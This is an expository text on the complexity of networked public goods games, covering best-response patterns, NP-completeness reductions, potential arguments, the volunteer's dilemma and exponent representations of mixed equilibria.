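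The problem is no easier on sparse networks. In Papadimitriou and Peng's original network, no player has more than three predecessors or lends to more than three others. Aviezri Fraenkel had already proved a stronger result for kernels, as *On the Kernel and Related Problems in Interval Digraphs* (2021) recounts. He showed that deciding whether a kernel exists stays NP-complete on networks that can be drawn without crossing arcs and where each point has at most three arcs, with at most two entering and at most two leaving. Reversing the arcs preserves these properties, so the result also holds for pure equilibria.

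The problem is also hard in the divisible version of the game if we ask for an equilibrium in which everyone contributes either the full amount or nothing. Huang and colleagues point out that the players' best responses are then the same as in the best-shot game.

It is less clear whether such networks arise in practice. Papadimitriou and Peng concede that some of their motivating examples, such as cities downwind of each other or colleagues who live on each other's way to work, are arguably transitive. Transitive networks always have a pure equilibrium that is easy to find. They expect hard cases in social networks, in the infection networks of epidemic models and in file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent, where the benefits aren't transitive.

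The translation also works in the other direction. A pure equilibrium is an assignment that satisfies one clause per arc ("these two players don't both buy") and one clause per player ("this player or one of its predecessors buys"). We can therefore check a particular network with a SAT solver, a program for satisfying logical formulas. SAT solvers often handle large formulas well, but because the problem is NP-complete, we shouldn't expect them to be fast on every network.

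### When more than one unit is useful

In the best-shot game, a second tile cutter adds no benefit. Papadimitriou and Peng also consider goods where extra units may help. A player's benefit is X(k), where k is the number of buyers among the player and its predecessors. X is the same for every player and never decreases, and X(0) = 0. X can exceed 1, so the price p can be any positive number.

Suppose t of a player's predecessors buy. If the player buys too, its benefit rises by X(t + 1) − X(t), which we call a step of X. The player buys if the step is greater than p and abstains if it is smaller. Only these comparisons matter for pure equilibria, so we can replace X with a best-response pattern, a list with a 1 for each step above p and a 0 for each step below it. The best-shot game has steps 1, 0, 0, 0, ... and the pattern 1000...

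Papadimitriou and Peng found three classes of benefit for which the question is easy.

X is flat if its first step is smaller than p, so the pattern starts with 0. Nobody then wants to be the only buyer, so "nobody buys" is an equilibrium on every network. This equilibrium is easy to find, but the players may do better in another one. Suppose one pump cannot drain a flooded street but two can, so that X(1) = 0 and X(2) = 1, and p = 0.6. Two neighbors who benefit from each other's pumps get 0 each if neither buys and 0.4 each if both do, and both outcomes are equilibria.

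X is steep if every step is greater than p, so the pattern is 111... Every player then buys, regardless of what the others do. For example, each further unit of the good might be worth 1 and cost 0.6.

X is alternating if its steps are greater than p when t is even and smaller than p when t is odd, so the pattern is 101010... In this case no equilibrium is obvious and there may be none, but a fast algorithm can determine whether one exists.

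Papadimitriou and Peng proved that the question is NP-complete for every other X. They call the result a dichotomy because no X gives a problem of intermediate difficulty.

The problem is hard for most goods that people would call public goods. If X has a ceiling, it cannot be steep or alternating, because both require infinitely many steps greater than p. The problem is then easy only if the price is above X(1), when no player would buy if nobody else did. For example, a good with diminishing returns might have first three units worth 1, 0.7 and 0.2, and further units worth nothing. Its pattern is 1000... at a price of 0.8, 11000... at 0.6 and 111000... at 0.1. The problem is hard for all three patterns and becomes easy only at prices above 1.

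### Solving the alternating case

With an alternating benefit, a player buys exactly when an even number of its predecessors buy. Write s_i = 1 if player i buys and s_i = 0 if it abstains. Then for every player i,

s_i + (sum of s_j over i's predecessors j) = 1 (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means that only the remainder after division by 2 counts, so that 1 + 1 = 0. If the sum over the predecessors is even, s_i has to be 1, and if it is odd, s_i has to be 0.

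Take the ring 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 with an extra arc from 2 to 1. Player 1 has predecessors 2 and 3, player 2 has predecessor 1, and player 3 has predecessor 2. The equations are

- s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 1
- s_2 + s_1 = 1
- s_3 + s_2 = 1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives s_3 = 0. The third then gives s_2 = 1, and the second gives s_1 = 0. So in the only pure equilibrium, player 2 buys and the others do not.

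Without the extra arc, the first equation becomes s_1 + s_3 = 1. Each player then appears in two of the three equations, so the left-hand sides add up to 0 modulo 2, while the right-hand sides add up to 3, which is 1 modulo 2. There is therefore no pure equilibrium. If instead all three players lend to each other, all three equations read s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 1. The four solutions are the three with a single buyer and the one where everybody buys. When everybody buys, each player has two buying predecessors, and a third unit is worth more than it costs.

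The usual method of eliminating one unknown at a time solves such equations in about n^3 steps, or reveals that they have no solution.

### Why the other benefits are hard

The proof for the remaining patterns reuses the same network. The only change is to player A, who can borrow from a clause's three literal players, because A's reaction to two or three buyers depends on the pattern.

In the patterns that begin with 10, a player with one predecessor still does the opposite of that predecessor, so the variables' paths and player B work as before. The ring still has no equilibrium when B abstains and at least one when B buys. The clause's players can therefore all be content exactly when A abstains, and the pattern's third and fourth entries determine when A does so.

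| Pattern begins | A abstains when the number of true literals is | Problem that the network expresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1, 2 or 3 | 3SAT |
| 1001 | 1 or 2 | not-all-equal SAT |
| 1011 | 1 | one-in-three SAT |
| 1010 | 1 or 3 | linear equations modulo 2 |

An assignment solves not-all-equal SAT if it gives every clause at least one true and at least one false literal. It solves one-in-three SAT if it gives every clause exactly one true literal. *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs* (Gilboa and Nisan, 2022) uses one-in-three SAT to prove hardness on undirected networks. Both problems are NP-complete, which settles the second and third rows.

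The last row gives no hardness, because "an odd number of these literals is true" is a linear equation. But if X isn't alternating, the alternation must break somewhere. In 10100000..., it breaks at the fifth entry. Papadimitriou and Peng add two players who have no predecessors and lend to everybody else. These two always buy, so everyone else already has two buying predecessors and reacts according to the pattern from its third entry on, which is 1000... The game on the rest of the network is then the best-shot game. If the alternation breaks later, a larger even number of extra players shifts the pattern further, and the shifted pattern always begins with 1000, 1001 or 1011.

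Adding players also works for patterns that begin with more than one 1. For 11000..., adding one player turns the game into the best-shot game for the others.

This trick fails for a pattern such as 1101010..., because skipping the first entry leaves 101010..., which is alternating and therefore easy. Papadimitriou and Peng avoid this problem by having the extra player lend to everyone except the A players. An A player then follows the pattern from its beginning, 1101, and abstains only when exactly two of its clause's literals are true. Requiring exactly two true literals means requiring exactly one false one, so this is one-in-three SAT with every literal negated.

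### When a step equals the price

All of this assumes that no step of X equals p. If one does, some players may be indifferent between buying and abstaining, and a pattern of 0s and 1s no longer describes what they do. Almost every price avoids this problem. For example, if the values of X have one decimal place, so do its steps, and a price of 0.61 cannot equal any of them. Papadimitriou and Peng use the same idea in general by choosing as p a fraction with a much larger denominator than any value of X.

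They also give an example of what goes wrong with ties. Let p < 1, X(1) = 1, and X(k) = 1 + p for k ≥ 2, so the steps are 1, p, 0, 0 and so on. A player buys if no predecessor buys, is indifferent if exactly one does, and abstains if two or more do. On the one-way ring of three, it is now an equilibrium for everybody to buy, because each player has exactly one buying predecessor. The ring therefore no longer rules anything out. The variables' paths fail as well, since a player whose only predecessor buys is free to buy too.

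Replacing the ring requires a network with no pure equilibrium under these rules. Papadimitriou and Peng propose one with seven players and 21 arcs, where player i lends to players i + 1, i + 2 and i + 4, with player 1 following player 7. However, this network has a pure equilibrium in which players 1, 3 and 4 buy. Player 5 can borrow from all three and does not buy. Each of the other six players can borrow from exactly one buyer, so none gains by switching.

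A larger network of the same kind does work. The seven-player network is a tournament, where exactly one arc joins each pair of players. In a tournament at most three players can buy. Four buyers would have six arcs among them, so at least one would have two or more buying predecessors and would rather abstain. The same is true with more than four buyers. So a tournament has no pure equilibrium if, for any three players, somebody else lends to all three. If three or fewer players buy, some other player lends to all of them, has no buying predecessor, and so wants to buy too.

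Paul Erdős introduced this condition, known as Schütte's property, in 1963, according to *Schuttes property for sets of tournaments and an application to dice games* (2026). The seven-player network satisfies it for every two players but not for every three. A 19-player network satisfies it for every three if the players are numbered 0 to 18 and i lends to j whenever j − i is a nonzero square modulo 19. This network has no pure equilibrium even with the tie.

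That repairs the example but doesn't prove that the game with ties is NP-hard, because the rest of the construction would need replacing too. Papadimitriou and Peng suspect, but have not proved, that the same dichotomy holds when ties are allowed.

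## What if a player's wish to buy depends on how many neighbors buy?

On a directed network, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete for most goods. On an undirected network, a pure equilibrium always exists if each further unit of the good is worth less than the last, and players reach one quickly by changing their choices one at a time. The hard cases are mostly those where a player alternates between wanting and not wanting to buy as more of its neighbors buy.

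### From benefits to patterns

As on directed networks, a best-response pattern has a 1 for each step of the benefit X above the price p and a 0 for each step below it. Its entries now refer to 0, 1, 2, ... buying neighbors. Here are five goods at p = 0.6:

| Steps of X | Pattern | A player buys if |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, ... | 1000... | no neighbor buys |
| 1, 0.7, 0.2, 0, ... | 11000... | at most one neighbor buys |
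| 0, 1, 0, 0, ... | 0100... | exactly one neighbor buys |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, ... | 10100... | no neighbor or exactly two neighbors buy |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, ... | 00111... | at least two neighbors buy |

The first row is the best-shot game. The third row fits the flooded street that takes two pumps to drain, if a third pump adds nothing. The fourth row fits a street where one pump is enough for ordinary rain and three are enough for a flood, but two are no better than one.

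A pattern is decreasing if it never goes from 0 to 1, and increasing if it never goes from 1 to 0. Both kinds are called monotone. The third and fourth patterns are not monotone. A pattern is finite if it contains finitely many 1s, as it always does when the benefit has a ceiling.

### Decreasing patterns

A finite decreasing pattern consists of m ones followed by zeros, so a player buys if fewer than m of its neighbors do. Max Klimm and Maximilian Stahlberg proved in 2023 that these games always have a pure equilibrium on an undirected network, and that players who take turns switching to their best response reach one after polynomially many switches. As Gilboa (2024) notes in *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games*, the reason is that the game has a potential. One that works is

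Φ = (m − 1/2) × (number of buyers) − (number of links between buyers).

A player starts buying only if at most m − 1 neighbors buy. This adds m − 1/2 to Φ for the new buyer and subtracts at most m − 1 for the player's links to other buyers. A player stops buying only if at least m neighbors buy. This subtracts m − 1/2 from Φ and adds at least m for the links removed. Either way, Φ rises by at least 1/2. When m = 1, Φ is the potential of the best-shot game.

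In a triangle with m = 2, Φ is 1.5 with one buyer, 2 with two and 1.5 with three. If all three players buy, one drops out, and if only one buys, a second joins. Either way, two players end up buying, and each has one buying neighbor.

Φ never exceeds (m − 1/2)n for n players and never falls below minus the number of links. The players therefore make at most (2m − 1)n switches plus two for every link. For 60 players who are all neighbors of each other, with m = 2, the limit is 3,720 switches. The argument also works if each player i has its own threshold m_i, because we can count m_i − 1/2 for each buyer instead of m − 1/2.

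Gilboa and Nisan had found a different algorithm for 11000... the year before. It starts with a maximal independent set S and has every member of S buy. It then goes through the other players and lets each one buy if exactly one neighbor is buying at that moment. Only a member of S can end up dissatisfied, and only if at least two of its neighbors buy. Those neighbors have no other neighbor in S, so the algorithm replaces the dissatisfied member with them and starts again. S grows each time, so this happens at most n times. In a star with five leaves, S might at first contain only the center. All five leaves then buy, which leaves the center with too many buying neighbors, so the leaves replace it in S. In the next round the center does not buy, and everyone is satisfied.

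### When some links count for more

Klimm and Stahlberg also studied weighted links, where a link of weight 3 to a buyer counts as three buying neighbors. If Φ subtracts the total weight of the links between buyers, it still rises by at least 1/2 with every switch, so decreasing patterns still guarantee a pure equilibrium. But a weight of a billion billion has only 19 digits, and Φ may have to rise by that much in small steps. Klimm and Stahlberg proved that finding an equilibrium with weighted links is PLS-complete.

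PLS stands for "polynomial local search". In a PLS problem, every candidate solution has a score, and there is a quick way to find a better candidate among its close variants or confirm that there is none. The task is to find a candidate that none of its close variants beats. One must exist because there are finitely many candidates and the score can't keep rising forever, whereas in PPAD a solution exists because a path must end. Repeatedly moving to a better candidate may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PLS-complete if it is in PLS and every other PLS problem translates into it.

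A game with large weights is hard only if its thresholds also have many digits. If m = 5, one buying neighbor on a link of weight 5 is enough to make a player abstain, so we can reduce every larger weight to 5 without changing anybody's choice. The climb is then short again.

### Asking for at least one buyer

If a pattern starts with 0, "nobody buys" is always an equilibrium, so Gilboa and Nisan ask whether there is a non-trivial equilibrium, one with at least one buyer. If a pattern starts with 1, every equilibrium is non-trivial.

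For increasing patterns, this question is easy. Suppose a player buys if at least two neighbors do. We start with everybody buying, then keep removing players who have fewer than two buying neighbors until no such players remain. In a triangle with a fourth player attached to one corner, the fourth player drops out and the other three keep buying. On a path, everybody drops out, so there is no non-trivial equilibrium. Yu and colleagues point out that the remaining buyers form what graph theorists call a k-core, here with k = 2.

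Papadimitriou and Peng had asked about 0100..., where a player buys if exactly one neighbor does. Buyers then come in pairs of neighbors, and no abstainer may have exactly one buying neighbor. On a path, if the first player abstains, the second must abstain too, since otherwise the first would have exactly one buying neighbor. The same reasoning applies to each later player, so nobody buys. If the first player buys, the second buys and the third abstains. The third can abstain only if it has a second buying neighbor, so the fourth must buy, and the fifth must buy to give the fourth its one buying neighbor. A path therefore has a non-trivial equilibrium only if it has 2, 5, 8, ... players. A ring has one if its length is a multiple of three, and in a complete network any two players can be the buyers.

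Gilboa and Nisan proved, by a translation from one-in-three SAT, that on general networks the question is NP-complete for this pattern.

### A gadget for "exactly one"

Each clause becomes a gadget of nine players: three literal players, a partner for each of them, and three inner players. The literal players are neighbors of each other and of all three partners. The inner players are neighbors of each other, and each is also a neighbor of one literal player and that player's partner.

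Suppose the first literal player and its partner buy. The second and third inner players then buy as a pair. The first inner player has four buying neighbors, the other two literal players have three each, and the other two partners have two each, so none of them buys. Gilboa and Nisan show that, apart from "nobody buys", the only equilibria of the gadget are this one and the two like it for the other literals. In each of these three equilibria, exactly one literal in the clause is true.

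Extra players connect the gadgets, and each of them has links only to literal players. Such a connecting player never buys in an equilibrium. It would need exactly one buying neighbor, and that literal player already buys with its partner, so it would have two buying neighbors and want to stop. A connecting player therefore abstains, and this is its best response only if the number of its buying neighbors isn't one. This has different effects depending on where the links go:

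- If it has links to two copies of the same literal, both copies buy or neither does.
- If it has links to all six literal players of two clauses, both clauses have a buyer or neither does. One buyer anywhere is then enough to ensure that every clause has a true literal.
- If it has links to "x" in one clause and to the two literals that stand beside "not-x" in another, then "x" buys exactly when "not-x" abstains.

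The non-trivial equilibria of the whole network correspond to the assignments that solve the one-in-three problem. No player has more than 13 links, so the proof covers every pattern that begins with 0, 1 and twelve 0s, whatever follows.

Copying players extends the result to every finite pattern that starts with 0 and contains a 1. Suppose the last 1 is at five buying neighbors. We replace each player with five copies and link all copies of any two players who were neighbors. Copies of the same player have the same neighbors, so in an equilibrium they all do the same thing, and the number of buying neighbors is always a multiple of five. The pattern has a 0 at zero, a 1 at five and only 0s after that, so the players react as they would under 0100... in the original network.

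### Every finite pattern

Gilboa and Nisan left the patterns 111000... and 10100... unsettled. The first is decreasing, so it is easy by Klimm and Stahlberg's result. Gilboa and, independently, Klimm and Stahlberg proved that the second is NP-complete. Klimm and Stahlberg's proof covers every pattern of the form 1 0^k 1 0* with k ≥ 1, in which a player buys when either no neighbors or exactly k + 1 neighbors buy.

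With 10100..., even an undirected network may have no pure equilibrium. Gilboa's example is a chain of four triangles in which each triangle shares a corner with the next. The players along the bottom are numbered 1 to 5, and those at the top are labeled A to D, so that A's neighbors are 1 and 2, B's are 2 and 3, and so on. A player at the top has only two neighbors, so it buys exactly when those two make the same choice.

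Suppose player 2 abstains. Then exactly one of players 1 and A buys, because each is the other's only possible source. Exactly one of players 3 and B also buys, because B does the opposite of 3. Player 2 then has two buying neighbors and should buy. So player 2 must buy in any equilibrium and, by symmetry, so must player 4. If player 3 also buys, then B and C each have two buying neighbors and buy, so player 3 has four buying neighbors and should abstain. If player 3 abstains, B and C abstain too, so player 3 has exactly two buying neighbors and should buy. Player 3 should switch in either case, so the game has no equilibrium.

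Gilboa turns this chain into a gadget by giving player B two outside neighbors. The chain then has an equilibrium only if exactly one of these two neighbors buys, so it can make "x" and "not-x" take opposite values.

Gilboa then proved that the question is NP-complete for every finite pattern that is not monotone. One step uses the copying trick with two copies of each player. Every player then has an even number of buying neighbors, so only every other entry of the pattern matters. For 1000100..., those entries are 10100..., which is hard. For 100100..., they are 1000..., which is the easy best-shot game, so this pattern needs a different argument. Gilboa gives each player an extra neighbor who always buys, which makes the original players react according to the pattern from its second entry on, 00100..., which starts with 0 and is hard. On a directed network, the extra buyer could be a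 player without predecessors, but on an undirected network it also responds to the player it serves, so Gilboa needs a fairly large gadget to keep it buying.

The new network may have an equilibrium in which no original player buys, which corresponds to the trivial equilibrium of the old network. Gilboa therefore builds a separate network for each original player, forces that player to buy, and checks all the networks. A translation like this, which may use several instances of the game to solve one instance of the original problem, is called a Turing reduction. A fast algorithm for the game would still give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

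The classification matters for goods that need a team, such as Gilboa's example of joint work that fails with too few contributors and gains nothing from extra ones. On undirected networks, goods with steadily diminishing returns always have an equilibrium that is easy to find, at every price. On directed networks the problem can be hard, as it is for the good with steps 1, 0.7 and 0.2 at p = 0.6.

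### Patterns without a last 1

Gilboa's theorem leaves out non-monotone patterns with infinitely many 1s, which require a benefit that grows without limit. Gilboa's construction for 10100... still settles some of these. No player in it has more than six neighbors, so any pattern that begins with 1010000 is NP-complete.

The alternating pattern 101010... leads to linear equations modulo 2, as on directed networks, but on an undirected network these equations always have a solution. If they contradicted each other, some group with an odd number of players would have equations whose left-hand sides add up to 0. Every member would then have an odd number of neighbors within the group, so these numbers would add up to an odd total. But the total must be even, because it counts each link twice. For 010101..., the right-hand sides are all 0, and elimination shows whether there is a solution other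 than "nobody buys".

Gilboa left the general classification of infinite patterns open. For example, the theorem doesn't cover the pattern 10111..., where a player buys unless exactly one neighbor does.

Graph theorists study an equivalent problem. *Residue Domination in Bounded-Treewidth Graphs* (2024) defines a (σ, ρ)-set as a set of points in which the number of neighbors each point has in the set belongs to σ if the point is in the set and to ρ if it is not. The buyers in a pure equilibrium form such a set if σ contains the positions of the 1s in the pattern and ρ contains the positions of the 0s.

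There is also no full classification of games that allow ties, where a player is indifferent between buying and not buying. Yang and Wang (2020) proved in *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games* that deciding whether such a game has a non-trivial equilibrium can be NP-complete. In their example, a player with exactly three buying neighbors is indifferent, and every other player prefers not to buy. A non-trivial equilibrium is then a group of buyers who each have exactly three neighbors in the group, and deciding whether a network contains such a group is NP-complete. Gilboa and Nisan's theorem was the first to show hardness for identical players without relying on ties.

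### When players differ

Yu and colleagues let players have different benefits and prices. Their results, one of which rests on a correction by Yang and Wang, are these:

| Players | Any undirected network | Complete network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| different benefits and prices | hard | fast | fast |
| same benefit, different prices | hard | fast | fast |
| same benefit and price | hard | fast | fast |
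| same benefit and price, increasing steps | fast | fast | fast |

In the second and third rows, "hard" refers to finding an equilibrium in which some players buy and others don't.

Adding a single unusual player to the best-shot game can make it hard to decide whether an equilibrium exists. Yu and colleagues add a player T who is everybody's neighbor and buys if at least one but fewer than k neighbors do. If T buys, everyone else abstains, but then T should abstain too. So in any equilibrium T abstains and the other buyers form a maximal independent set, which must have at least k members or T would buy. An equilibrium exists exactly when the original network contains an independent set of size k, and deciding that is NP-complete. For example, a star with five leaves has an equilibrium for k = 5 but not for k = 6.

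A game with two players has no pure equilibrium if one wants to do the same as the other and the other wants to do the opposite. Different prices alone can also rule out a pure equilibrium. Yu and colleagues give an example with three players on a path, who face prices of 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Before subtracting the price, buying gives a player a benefit of 1.5 if no neighbors buy, 3.5 if one does and 0.5 if two do. The first player always buys, and the third does whatever the middle one does. If the middle player buys, both neighbors buy and it would do better to stop. If it doesn't buy, only the first player buys and the middle player would do better to start. Maiti and Dey (2020) proved in *On Parameterized Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Game* that players with identical benefits and prices always have a pure equilibrium on paths, rings and complete networks, and on networks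 split into two groups where each player's neighbors are exactly the members of the other group.

Yu and colleagues also tried a search method on a Facebook network of 4,093 people and 88,234 links. They simulated 1,000 games for each of several mixes of players with increasing steps and players with decreasing steps. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the method found sets of purchases in which no player could gain as much as 0.02 by switching. When all the players were of one kind, it always found an exact equilibrium, which always exists in those cases. The experiment suggests that near-equilibria are common in such networks, but the benefit functions came from a few smooth families, unlike those in the hardness proofs.

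### One decision per link

A vaccination protects everyone a person meets, but people can wear a mask with some acquaintances and not with others. Hamm and de Lima (2026) model choices like mask wearing in *Edge-Binary Public Goods Games*. Each player decides for each link separately whether to buy. A player's benefit depends on the number of links it buys for plus the number of neighbors that buy for their link to it, so a link counts twice if both players buy for it.

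Identical players may then have no pure equilibrium, even on a path of three. Suppose paying for a link costs 1, and a player's benefit is 0 if the count is zero, 2 if it is one, two or three, and 100 if it is four. Only the middle player has two links, so only that player can reach a count of four.

- If neither end player pays, the middle player pays for one link, and the end player on the other side then wants to pay.
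- If both end players pay, the middle player pays for both links to get 100. Each end player then has a count of two and could save its payment.
- If only one end player pays, the middle player already has a benefit of 2 and cannot reach four, so it pays nothing. The other end player has a benefit of 0 and wants to pay.

Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete in these games. It stays hard even when the network can be drawn without crossing links and no player has more than four neighbors. It is also hard on complete networks, where Yu and colleagues' algorithm solves the ordinary game quickly.

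The edge-binary game is easier than the ordinary game in one respect. When all players have the same benefit and every link costs the same, Hamm and de Lima give an algorithm that decides whether there is an equilibrium with at most κ payments. Its running time is a fixed power of the network's size, multiplied by a factor that depends only on κ. For the ordinary game with at most κ buyers, Maiti and Dey found evidence that no such algorithm exists. Nash's theorem guarantees that the edge-binary game has a mixed equilibrium, but Hamm and de Lima leave open how hard it is to compute one.

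## What do mixed equilibria look like, and can they be written down exactly?

A directed network may have no pure equilibrium, but by Nash's theorem it always has a mixed one. The best-shot game always has an equilibrium in which each player buys with probability 0, 1 or 1 − p^y, where p is the price and y is a positive rational number. These probabilities can be irrational even when p is rational. For p = 1/2, there is a network of nine players whose only equilibrium contains irrational probabilities, so it can't be written as a list of fractions.

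### Keeping each other indifferent

A player randomizes only if q_i, the chance that none of its predecessors buys, is exactly p. It is then indifferent between buying and not buying, so its own payoff doesn't determine how often it buys. If its successors must also be indifferent, that requirement does.

The one-way ring 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 has no pure equilibrium. If any player's choice were certain, the next player would do the opposite, and so on around the ring, which would make the equilibrium pure. All three players therefore randomize. A player randomizes only if its predecessor abstains with probability p, so each buys with probability 1 − p. This is the only equilibrium, and the same argument works for every one-way ring of odd length. In a one-way ring of even length, these probabilities give a third equilibrium in addition to the two pure ones.

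As in Ann and Ben's mixed equilibrium, each player in the ring has an expected payoff of only 1 − p, the same as with no network. The benefit of sometimes borrowing exactly offsets the risk of having nobody to borrow from. At p = 0.6, the probability that nobody buys is 0.6^3, or about 0.22.

### The volunteer's dilemma

On a complete network, where all n players are neighbors, one buyer serves everybody. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied this situation as a model of "diffusion of responsibility", Darley and Latané's 1968 term for what happens when many people witness an emergency and each leaves it to the others to help. Palfrey and Rosenthal published a related model in 1984, in which a good may require more than one contributor.

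There are n pure equilibria, each with a single buyer. Diekmann (1993) observes that players usually can't reach one of these without coordination, because nothing about the network singles out who should buy. If everybody buys with the same probability s, each player is indifferent when (1 − s)^(n−1) = p, so

s = 1 − p^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody buys is (1 − s)^n, or p^(n/(n−1)). With p = 1/2, the numbers are these:

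| Players | Each buys with probability | Nobody buys with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.0070 | 0.497 |

Each player must face a chance of exactly p that nobody else buys. If each player buys with probability s, the chance that nobody buys at all is p(1 − s). As the group grows, s falls toward zero and this chance rises toward p, so the good is less likely to be available in a larger group, even though more people could buy it.

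The mixed equilibrium also gives the players a lower total payoff than a pure one. With ten players and p = 1/2, each player's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium is 0.5, for a total of 5. In a pure equilibrium, the buyer also gets 0.5 and the other nine get 1 each, for a total of 9.5.

The formula predicts that in larger groups, individuals contribute less often and the good is provided less often. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm the first prediction but typically not the second. The symmetric equilibrium is therefore a better guide to the direction in which individuals adjust than to the outcome for the group.

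### Exponents

On less regular networks the conditions are products of different probabilities, which are awkward to solve. Taking logarithms turns them into sums. For each player, let the exponent y_i be the number for which

1 − s_i = p^(y_i).

At p = 0.6, some exponents and the corresponding buying probabilities are:

| Exponent | Probability of buying | At p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
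| 1/2 | 1 − √p | 0.225 |
| 1 | 1 − p | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 − p^2 | 0.64 |
| infinity | 1 | 1 |

The exponent measures how much a player's successors can rely on that player to buy. A predecessor with exponent 2 is as useful to a successor as two predecessors who each buy with probability 1 − p.

The chance that none of player i's predecessors buys is now p raised to the sum of their exponents. Since p is less than 1, this chance is above p exactly when the sum is below 1. The conditions for an equilibrium become:

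- If the predecessors' exponents sum to less than 1, the player buys for sure, and its exponent is infinite.
- If they sum to more than 1, the player never buys, and its exponent is 0.
- If they sum to exactly 1, the player may have any exponent.

The price no longer appears, so a list of exponents that gives an equilibrium at one price gives an equilibrium at every price between 0 and 1, but with different probabilities.

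Sums make the equilibria of the complete network easier to find. Suppose k of the players randomize, where k is at least 2, and the rest never buy. Each of the k needs the exponents of the other k − 1 to sum to 1, so all k have the same exponent, 1/(k − 1). For each player who never buys, the others' exponents sum to k/(k − 1), which is more than 1, so abstaining is the right choice. If one player buys for sure, everybody else abstains. Each non-empty set of players therefore gives exactly one equilibrium, so n players have 2^n − 1 equilibria. Two players have three, as in the example of Ann and Ben, and ten players have 1,023.

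Papadimitriou and Peng introduced this change of variable to translate the best-shot game into what they call a threshold game, in which each player has a number between 0 and 1. The number must be 1 if the predecessors' numbers sum to less than a threshold and 0 if they sum to more, and it can take any value in that range if the sum equals the threshold. An exponent above 1 makes every successor abstain, so we can lower any exponent above 2 to 2 without affecting anyone else. Halving all the exponents then gives an equilibrium of the threshold game with threshold 1/2.

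### One pattern at a time

The remaining difficulty is finding who buys for sure, who never buys and who randomizes. Given that, the exponents are easy to compute.

Take five players in a circle, each of whom lends to the next two. Player 1 lends to 2 and 3, player 2 lends to 3 and 4, and so on around. There are 3^5 = 243 ways to assign the three roles. Here is what happens with three of them:

- If player 1 buys for sure, 2 and 3 abstain. Player 4 can borrow only from those two, so it has to buy. But player 4 lends to player 1, who would then rather abstain, so there is no such equilibrium.
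- If all five randomize, the exponents of any two players next to each other must sum to 1. Going once around the circle shows that every exponent is 1/2, so everybody buys with probability 1 − √p.
- If 1, 2 and 4 randomize and the others abstain, then 1 lends to 2, 2 lends to 4 and 4 lends to 1. This is the one-way ring of three, so all three exponents are 1. Player 3 sees a sum of 2 and player 5 a sum of 1, so both are willing to abstain.

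The second and third assignments both give equilibria. At p = 1/2, the second has an irrational probability, about 0.293, and the third has only the probabilities 0 and 1/2.

On any network, once the roles are fixed, the exponents of the players who randomize need only satisfy linear conditions. For each player who randomizes, the predecessors' exponents must sum to exactly 1. For a player who buys for sure, that sum must be at most 1. For a player who never buys, either the sum must be at least 1 or some predecessor must buy for sure. Finding exponents that meet these conditions is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

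At least one equilibrium has only rational exponents. By Nash's theorem, the conditions have a solution for at least one assignment of roles. (We allow a randomizing player's exponent to be 0, since that player is indifferent anyway.) The solutions for that assignment form a region with flat sides, which has a corner because no exponent is negative. At a corner, enough of the conditions hold with equality to determine every exponent. These equalities are linear equations whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, and solving them takes only the four basic operations of arithmetic, so the exponents at the corner are rational.

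So every network has an equilibrium in which all the exponents are rational or infinite. The rational exponents are also reasonably short to write down. A general limit on the determinants of matrices of 0s and 1s implies that with 60 players, no denominator needs more than 37 digits.

Some equilibria have irrational exponents. If four players are linked in an undirected ring, players 1 and 3 can have any two exponents that sum to 1, such as 1/√2 and 1 − 1/√2, and so can players 2 and 4. At the corners of this region, however, every exponent is 0 or 1.

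Trying every assignment is hopeless for large networks, since 60 players have about 4 × 10^28 of them. Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions*, proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a threshold game is in PPAD. Finding exact exponents for the best-shot game is therefore in PPAD. It is also PPAD-hard, because the hardness result stated for threshold games in *PPAD-Completeness of Contiguous Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Additive Valuations* (2026) includes exact equilibria. So the problem stays in PPAD even when the answer must be exact, provided that it can be given as exponents.

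### A three-player gadget

The five-player circle has an equilibrium with irrational probabilities, but it also has a rational one. To rule out rational equilibria, we need to force a player's exponent to take a particular fractional value in every equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Peng build the arithmetic gates in their hardness proof from a small network that does this.

The gadget is a one-way ring of three players, v → a → b → v, in which player a can also borrow from some outside players, the inputs. Nobody outside lends to b or v, but v may lend to anyone. Let x be the sum of the inputs' exponents. In every equilibrium,

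y_v = max(1 − x, 0).

Player v's exponent is the amount by which the sum of the inputs' exponents falls short of 1, and v never buys if that sum is already at least 1. The proof starts with the sum that player a sees, x + y_v.

- Suppose the sum is less than 1. Then a buys for sure, b abstains, and v, who can borrow only from b, buys for sure. But then y_v is infinite, so the sum is not less than 1 after all. This case is impossible.
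- Suppose the sum is more than 1. Then a abstains, b buys for sure and v abstains, so y_v = 0. The sum is then just x, so x is more than 1 and the formula holds.
- Suppose the sum is exactly 1. Then y_v = 1 − x, and since exponents are never negative, x is at most 1. The formula holds again.

With no inputs, the gadget is the plain ring of three and v has exponent 1. If p = 0.6 and there is one input, who buys with probability 0.2, then player a must face a 0.6 chance that neither the input nor v buys. So v abstains with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and buys with probability 0.25. If the input instead buys with probability 0.5, a can borrow from it with probability 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so v never buys.

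The gadget also has an equilibrium for every x. If x is less than 1, v randomizes, so b must have exponent 1, and therefore a must too. If x is 1 or more, a can abstain while b buys.

### Contributions of any size

The gadget's formula is familiar from the version of the game in which players can contribute any amount. In Bramoullé and Kranton's model, each player tops up its neighbors' contributions to a total of e*. If we measure contributions in units of e*, player i's best response is to contribute

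x_i = max(1 − (sum of x_j over i's predecessors j), 0).

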